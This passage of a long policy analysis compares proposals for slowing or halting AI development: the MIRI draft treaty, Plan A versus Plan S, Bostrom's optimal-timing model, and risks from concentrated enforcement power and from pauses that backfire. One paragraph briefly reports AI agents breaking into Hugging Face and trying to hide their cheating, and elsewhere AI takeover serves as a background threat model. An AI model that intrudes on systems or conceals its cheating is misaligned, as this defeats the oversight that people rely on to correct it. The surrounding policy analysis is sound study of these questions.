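The limit on unmonitored chips supports this rule. Suppose an H100 does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Sixteen of them, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade the inspections, since better methods would undermine the thresholds. Its drafters worry about sudden advances as much as gradual ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the calculations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress in one step.

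They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Governments would interview these people, gather intelligence and run whistleblower programmes. Developers training models between the two thresholds could use only approved methods, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of illegal research.

People could keep using existing AI models, and companies could build new systems for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. The authors accept that their agreement would sacrifice some useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

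They leave the conditions for ending the halt open but suggest several. Alignment researchers might first need years of success on related problems and wide agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the stronger AI cautiously.

An AI 2040 author sees this exit as the weak point because a ban on AI research would also slow the alignment research that everyone was waiting for. A supporter of a shutdown replies that safety researchers could ask the governing body for more compute, and independent experts could confirm that they needed it. This might work for a few large projects, but it would be a slow way to run a field in which most experiments fail.

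The draft was written in November 2025, in the belief that it would be enough if governments adopted it then. Its aim was to stop AI before it could automate AI research. A year later, AI systems do a growing share of that research. By the draft's reasoning, governments that banned new training today might also have to restrict what people do with existing models.

### Where Plan S and Plan A part

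Plan S can be milder than the MIRI agreement. In the version Lifland finds most appealing, governments halt capability gains for at least three to five years. They then let AI advance to expert level and eventually to superintelligence, but much more slowly than under Plan A. He considers this far better than a race but worse than Plan A.

His main reason is that the agreement may not last. If it ended after three years, AI systems better than today's would have done a lot of alignment research and helped people make decisions under Plan A. Plan S would have gained the world the same three years, but with less research and less help with decisions. If today's AI doubles the speed of alignment research and Plan A's improving systems quadruple it, three years produce 12 years' worth of research under Plan A and 6 under Plan S.

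That comparison leaves out that AI would still be below expert level after three years of Plan A, so the most productive stage would not have begun. It also leaves out the many new chips that Plan A would leave behind. Davidson, in the Forethought critique, calculates that if the deal collapsed in 2040, the resulting intelligence explosion would be about 600 times as fast as one without the deal, so a year of progress would take less than a day. A version of Plan S that also limited chip production would leave much more time to respond.

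Davidson adds that a faster explosion matters least to people who already expect a race to end in disaster, because it can hardly make the odds worse. Many supporters of a long halt expect this. The extra chips are a stronger objection for people who think a race would probably go well, because they could lose a lot if Plan A made it more dangerous.

Supporters of Plan S also think it would be harder to get wrong. One of them summarizes it as a rule against training new AI until there is very strong agreement that doing so is a good idea. Under Plan A, officials have to keep judging which models are safe while companies keep building stronger ones, and nobody has yet written regulations that reliably separate good safety cases from bad ones. The same supporter thinks Plan A makes sense only if government is surprisingly good, and would feel better about Plan A if corruption in the US government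 fell sharply.

The same supporter wants to break the companies' momentum so that they train new models rarely and carefully, and thinks this would take several years, much longer than the halt at the start of Plan A. The restraint of human cloning and, to some extent, nuclear power suggests that societies can hold back a technology this firmly. But developers of cloning never stood to gain anything like the money or military power that AI developers do.

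A ban on new training also gives governments a clear rule to defend, because everyone can see when a company has broken it. A ceiling just below expert level depends on tests that rivals may dispute. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one contributor thinks political momentum already favours Plan S and asks why campaigners don't use that momentum. The Sanders and Casar bill, which would outlaw roughly human-level AI, is closer to Plan S than to Plan A.

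Lifland grants that Plan A carries a higher risk of catastrophe from raising the ceiling too fast. But he points out that Plan S is simple only while the halt lasts. If governments ever want to resume, someone will have to make the same difficult judgements about stronger models, though with more time to prepare.

Some critics object more to what follows the pause than to the pause itself. One expects that even if Plan A avoided human extinction, it would almost certainly leave AI systems with nearly all the power and people with a tiny share of the future. That critic thinks Plan S might be slightly worse at preventing extinction but better at preventing this outcome. Someone who would be content to hand power to aligned AI has less reason to prefer Plan S.

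The plans are also more similar than their names suggest. Both begin with inspections and a halt, and both aim to reach superintelligence eventually. One supporter of a shutdown thinks governments that had carried out all of Plan A would need only two or three more steps to reach a shutdown. Because expert-level AI could arrive in 2027, any agreement signed soon would have to start with a long halt. Governments would have to choose between the plans once the inspections worked and somebody proposed to restart development.

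### Three quantities that decide between them

In a simple model, the choice between Plan A and Plan S depends on the yearly risk that the deal declines, the danger of expert-level AI, and how much that AI speeds up alignment research. Suppose researchers would solve alignment after ten years under Plan A and *n* years later under Plan S, because they would have less help from AI. Let *d* be the chance each year that the deal declines, and count any decline before researchers finish as a failure. Let *h* be the extra chance of catastrophe from running expert-level AI so early under Plan A. Plan A then succeeds with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)¹⁰, and Plan S with probability (1 − *d*)^(10 + *n*).

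The first case combines a fragile deal with fairly safe AI. The deal has a 6 percent chance of failing each year, which roughly matches AI 2040's forecast for ten years. Using expert-level AI adds a 10 percent risk but saves 20 years of work. Plan A has a 48 percent chance of success, while Plan S has a 16 percent chance because few such deals would last the 30 years it needs.

Now suppose the deal is sturdier, with a 1 percent risk of collapse each year, and the AI is more dangerous, with an extra danger of 30 percent. If the time saved is still 20 years, Plan A has a 63 percent chance of success and Plan S has a 74 percent chance. Waiting for a slow solution is then worthwhile, because the deal will probably last long enough to reach it.

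In general, Plan S is better when *h* is greater than 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*. The table gives that threshold, the extra danger above which a government should choose Plan S:

| Extra years that Plan S needs | 1% yearly risk of decline | 3% yearly risk | 6% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 46% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 71% |

The middle column is close to the record of the nuclear agreements in section 8. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. Even if all of that risk came from expert-level AI and Plan S avoided it, Plan S would be the better choice in only three of the nine cells. For someone who puts the danger at 75 percent, Plan S is the better choice in every cell. If AI labour saves only five years, because it cannot supply the insights that alignment needs, a much smaller danger is enough to favour Plan S.

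Lifland's own view fits this pattern. If the risk of decline were very low, he would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S possibly better. He would still want to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

The model treats every decline as a complete failure, which is harsh. Lifland gives a 25 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even in a race. If a failed deal left the world with those odds, the first case would give Plan A about 60 percent and Plan S about 37 percent. Plan A's advantage would shrink from 33 points to 23, because Plan S fails more often and so would benefit more from those odds. Research completed before the collapse would help Plan A, but the extra chips would hurt it.

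It also gives both deals the same yearly risk, but Lifland expects Plan S to be less durable than Plan A, and his critics expect it to be more durable (section 8). In the first case, Plan S would overtake Plan A if its simpler rule cut the yearly risk from 6 percent to below about 2.4 percent. Nobody has good evidence for or against a difference that large.

Governments could also start with one plan and switch to the other. Soares thinks research under Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to shut development down, so he does not consider attempting it completely hopeless. Lifland's version of Plan S allows a switch to Plan A after the first three to five years. By then, governments would have a better idea of how durable their agreement was, since fragile deals tend to fail early. They could also have spent those years using their existing models to try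 to break into their own data centres.

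## What delay costs and how slowing can backfire

A slowdown also delays the benefits of an aligned superintelligence, and the largest loss may be in medicine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, and points out that 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year slowdown. Superintelligence could not have saved all of them, because new treatments take time to test and distribute, but saving even a tenth would mean 62 million fewer deaths.

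Delay also reduces economic growth. If AI would raise growth from 3 to 10 percent a year, a slowdown that postponed this by five years would leave the economy 28 percent smaller at the end of those years than it would have been. Even if it then grew at 10 percent a year, it would stay about three and a half years behind. The poorest people lose most, because extra income matters most to them.

How much of this a slowdown gives up depends on what it stops. In AI 2040's scenario, the economy grows extremely fast even while governments hold AI at expert level, so the main loss is whatever only superintelligence could do. A halt at today's level would give up more. One sceptic of slowing notes that a halt ten years ago would have prevented AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has greatly helped biologists. Supporters of a halt reply that they would allow such specialised systems,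 but AlphaFold uses the same kind of neural networks as general AI, and a ban on research into those networks might have blocked it too.

Finally, delay prolongs exposure to the other dangers mentioned in section 2, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 percent a year. Each year of delay adds less than that if the first years after superintelligence are also dangerous, which he thinks is quite possible.

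### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Some people compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. The patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die first.

His model counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to build it now or never, building it lengthens the average life as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

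Waiting is a third option. Let people die at a rate *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it, and let AI risk start at *p* and fall at a constant rate *r*. The wait that gives the longest average life is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or none if that number is negative. With *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

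| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait is best when safety research is fast, because the risk is soon low. A short wait is usually best when research is very slow too, because people die during the delay while the risk barely changes. A long wait makes sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace.

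In a more detailed version, the pause begins when developers have a system they could deploy. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent a year for the five years after that. A risk of 50 percent would drop to about 26 percent in the first 1.3 years, but only to about 20 percent over the next five. The best pause in this model is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent.

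This supports pausing late, as in section 5, but mostly for less time than Plan A's five years. It can even support speeding up beforehand. If advanced AI is five years away and the risk is 50 percent, the best course under one version of the model is to reach it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice is dangerous if nobody can make developers pause once they reach advanced AI, and it depends on his assumption that the first months of a pause help most. If alignment is many separate problems, as in one of section 2's examples, later years of the pause could help more.

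The death rate matters even more. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. Carlsmith uses that lower figure and thinks 2.5 percent is much too high. With 0.75 percent in the formula, a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The lower rate is more accurate for a wait of a few years. Over several decades, the people now alive would grow old and die at higher rates, so the best figure would lie between the two.

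Carlsmith also doubts that the model describes what people want. If it did, they should already organise their lives around surviving until superintelligence, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom considers one possible reason, the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. That view would justify much longer delays, since the young would have more to lose from a failed launch and the old less to gain from a successful one. He rejects it because illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure, may be the main reasons people tire of life in old age. In a 1998 study, researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of one more year of life they would trade for excellent health, and over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

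### When to stop waiting

Under Section 2's rule, delay should continue as long as another year cuts AI risk by more than it adds in other risks and losses. If AI risk starts at 30 percent and falls by a fifth each year, the first year of delay removes 6 percentage points, the second 4.8 and the tenth 0.8.

Someone who counts only people now alive compares those gains with the share of them who die each year. Someone who also counts future generations cares far more about whether humanity survives to have them. Next to all the people who might ever live, this year's deaths are a small loss, so the main cost of waiting is the 0.1 percent yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe. The table shows how long each should wait, using both death rates for the first view:

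| Yearly fall in AI risk | People now alive, 2.5% die each year | People now alive, 0.75% die each year | Future generations, 0.1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 14 years | 53 years |
| 20% | 4 years | 10 years | 19 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |

In the middle row, AI risk is still 12 percent after 4 years, then falls to 3 percent after 10 and 0.4 percent after 19. Two governments that agree on every fact about alignment could therefore still disagree about when to resume.

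Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people would be a glaring moral omission. He thinks even a view that ignores them is compatible with a few years of delay, because he expects early safety work to lower the risk quite easily by at least a percentage point a year. He also warns campaigners against demanding formal proof or near-total agreement before anyone resumes. At some point, another year of waiting adds more danger than it removes, even though some AI risk remains.

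Bostrom does not claim that only living people matter. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". His earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations. Still, counting only living people may be a better guide to what governments will do, since voters give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

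Self-interest may better predict how the people who run AI companies will act than concern for humanity does. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. An old or sick leader has a stronger reason to hurry than a young one. Better safety methods could lead such a person to build superintelligence sooner, while the risk was still higher than a more patient person would accept.

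The best length for a pause also depends on death rates during it. In the version of Bostrom's model with a safety windfall, if death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds without superintelligence, the best pause for a 50 percent starting risk rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. If death rates double instead, the best pause for a 20 percent starting risk falls from 1.3 years to less than seven months. Pausing when AI is at expert level could lower or raise death rates, because AI systems might speed up medical research but might also help terrorists make biological weapons. Carlsmith thinks the weapons risk is one reason to pause earlier, if governments pause at all.

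### Who controls the enforcers

Anyone who can stop every AI developer in the world has enormous power. Carlsmith worries less about national regulators, because they can control an industry without taking part in it, as they already do when they approve medicines. There is no neutral regulator between countries, so the governments that enforce a slowdown may also control the strongest AI. He worries most about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military dominance and then makes everyone else slow down.

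An international regime would also need to be strong enough to overcome the commercial and military reasons for building better AI. Limits on chips might require only moderate surveillance. But inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as buildings to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly working on better methods, and Carlsmith finds that surveillance much scarier.

Suppose this power raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship by half a percentage point each year, and such a dictatorship would be as bad as extinction. Then, in the middle row of the last table, someone who counts future generations should wait 11 years instead of 19.

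*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, argues that the plan's protections are easy to remove. The plan has elaborate arrangements to keep countries from leaving, but nothing similar to make a government respect the privacy of people who use AI, so a government could keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules. One reader extended the argument to any plan that spreads power widely, saying that a similar plan always exists that gives more power to the governments carrying it out, and that they would have every reason to choose it.

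The critique also points out that governments could use the power to destroy a rival's compute for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI than America's, China might gain an advantage by starting a conflict in which each country destroyed the other's compute. Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, since radar can detect missiles. But whether there is an AI emergency might be a matter of opinion among experts who often disagree, so each side would find it hard to tell whether the other was responding to a real danger or using one as an excuse.

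Kokotajlo replied by asking whether any rival plan would do more to stop governments from becoming authoritarian, since he thinks a race would leave the best AI in even fewer hands (section 6). This is a good answer to people who prefer a race, but a weaker one to people who would rather halt AI before it could run a surveillance state.

Carlsmith would reduce the danger of concentrated power by dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and setting dates when their powers expire. He leaves open whether slowing makes the concentration of power more or less likely overall, because it also gives countries time to build better checks on how their leaders use AI.

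A leader that slows down can also lose its lead (section 3). If the leader is a democracy and its rival is not, the worst result is an authoritarian state with permanent military and economic dominance. An agreement that held every country at its current level would avoid the problem. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too quick to dismiss the danger of authoritarian dominance. Some assume that nobody could control superintelligence, and others that no dictatorship could be nearly as bad as extinction, but he is not sure of either claim.

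### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A government might exempt military projects, which would move AI development into secret programmes with less oversight. Regulators might require paperwork that did nothing to reduce the real dangers. A pause might cause a recession, which would make people more hostile to one another. Or companies might respond to the campaign by playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside.

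People might also stop listening to warnings if a call for a pause is ignored and nothing terrible happens. The 2023 open letter provides some evidence about this, since neither a pause nor a catastrophe followed it. The letter may have made its supporters less credible, but its failure did not stop the idea from spreading. By 2026, over a thousand AI company employees and several chief executives were asking for ways to slow down together.

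Campaigns can also inspire violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an attack motivated by fears about AI. Some opponents of AI celebrated it, and people in the safety movement condemned it. The article suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable, because the movement warned the public about AI before building a broad coalition to turn people's anger into political action.

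A temporary pause could become permanent even if nobody intended it to. Bostrom compares the decision to resume with getting into cold water, which a swimmer can keep putting off. Even patient, rational people could keep delaying. If the officials in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each new group will have time to wait a few more decades.

These dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement body and is unlikely to become permanent. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly of this kind. An international ban with good inspections is less likely to allow secret military projects, but more likely to become permanent because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

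One opponent of the 2023 pause campaign made predictions that people can now partly check. The first was that a pause would hurt alignment research by leaving researchers with only GPT-4 or weaker models to study. This prediction has held up well. Amodei now says much the same about the models of 2023, and some of the most impressive alignment research of 2026 used AI agents far more capable than GPT-4.

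The same critic thought researchers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", and that training would almost surely remove any secret plan to do harm. That optimism is harder to share now that agents have broken into Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. Nobody has shown that those agents had a long-term plan against people, but training had not removed their willingness to deceive.

The critic also expected AI to improve gradually unless a pause let better chips accumulate, which would cause a sudden jump when the pause ended. But progress accelerated in 2026 without a long pause, so continuing at full speed does not guarantee a gradual transition. The warning about accumulated chips still applies to plans that let chip production continue (section 8).

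The last prediction was that a pause would push research underground and into countries with weaker rules. Nobody has tested this, because no government has imposed a pause. The short waits at American companies in 2026 did little to limit research even inside those companies.

### Resilience as an alternative

The costs of slowing and of racing both look different if AI changes the world more slowly than its capabilities improve. Narayanan and Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They called AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but as tools that people learned to use.

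In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now describe AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. For example, AI might find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who use the obstacles to protect the status quo. They want institutions to reform, which here could mean finding faster ways to test drugs safely.

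If they are right, a slowdown may do less harm than Bostrom suggests. Suppose hospitals can run only 100 trials at a time, and thousands of promising drugs are already waiting. A year's delay in finding more drugs would hardly harm patients. But if each new drug went straight into a ten-year trial, a year's delay in discovery would still delay treatment by a year.

The same view also weakens the case for slowing, because people have more time to notice problems and respond if society absorbs AI slowly. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they see alignment as only one of many defences worth pursuing. They think the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so defences cannot rely on keeping the models from people who would misuse them.

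Resilience has practical advantages over a slowdown. A city that can keep its hospitals and power stations running through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or a misaligned AI. Building resilience doesn't require China's agreement, and it is still useful if fears of superintelligence turn out to be wrong. Better defences against pandemics would even make a slowdown less harmful, by lowering the risk people face while they wait.

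But people can recover from a disaster only if they are still in control afterwards, so the case for resilience is weakest for a superintelligence that could deliberately prevent recovery. It is also weaker if AI research speeds up so much that institutions have only months to change. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which should give some warning if the gap closes.

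Some measures also conflict with each other. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that wide access to AI helps people defend themselves against its misuse, while restricting access concentrates power. But if the main danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, wide access makes it worse. A government can improve its hospitals' security whatever it believes about superintelligence, but it can't both make the strongest models widely available and keep them in a few guarded data centres.

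### The price of a false alarm

People who want a slowdown often argue that if governments slow AI and the danger turns out to be imaginary, the world loses only some years of benefits, whereas if they don't slow it and the danger is real, everyone could die.

Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that the danger from AI is real, and that if it is, a five-year slowdown would cut the chance of extinction from 50 to 20 percent. The slowdown would then lower the overall risk by 3 percentage points, while five more years of exposure to other existential dangers would add half a point. Someone who counts future generations should therefore want to slow down, even though the danger is probably not real. Someone who counts only people alive today would rather continue, because the 3.75 percent of them who would die of ordinary causes during the delay outweigh the 3-point reduction in risk.

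Opponents answer that a false alarm can do more harm than delaying benefits by a few years, because a body powerful enough to enforce a worldwide slowdown may outlast the reason for creating it. If there is a 3 percent chance that it becomes a permanent dictatorship as bad as extinction, the expected loss for someone who counts future generations rises from 0.5 to 3.5 points, and the slowdown is no longer worthwhile. But if the danger from AI is 50 percent likely to be real, the same slowdown lowers the risk by 15 points, which far outweighs the loss.

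A slowdown with less intrusive enforcement would be easier to justify on weak evidence. Amodei's proposed wait between models, for example, needs testers and regulators in one country rather than inspectors with access to every data centre in the world, but it gains only a few months. Governments could limit the powers of a stronger regime by making them expire every few years unless legislatures renewed them. But a new government could then end the slowdown by doing nothing, even if the danger was real.
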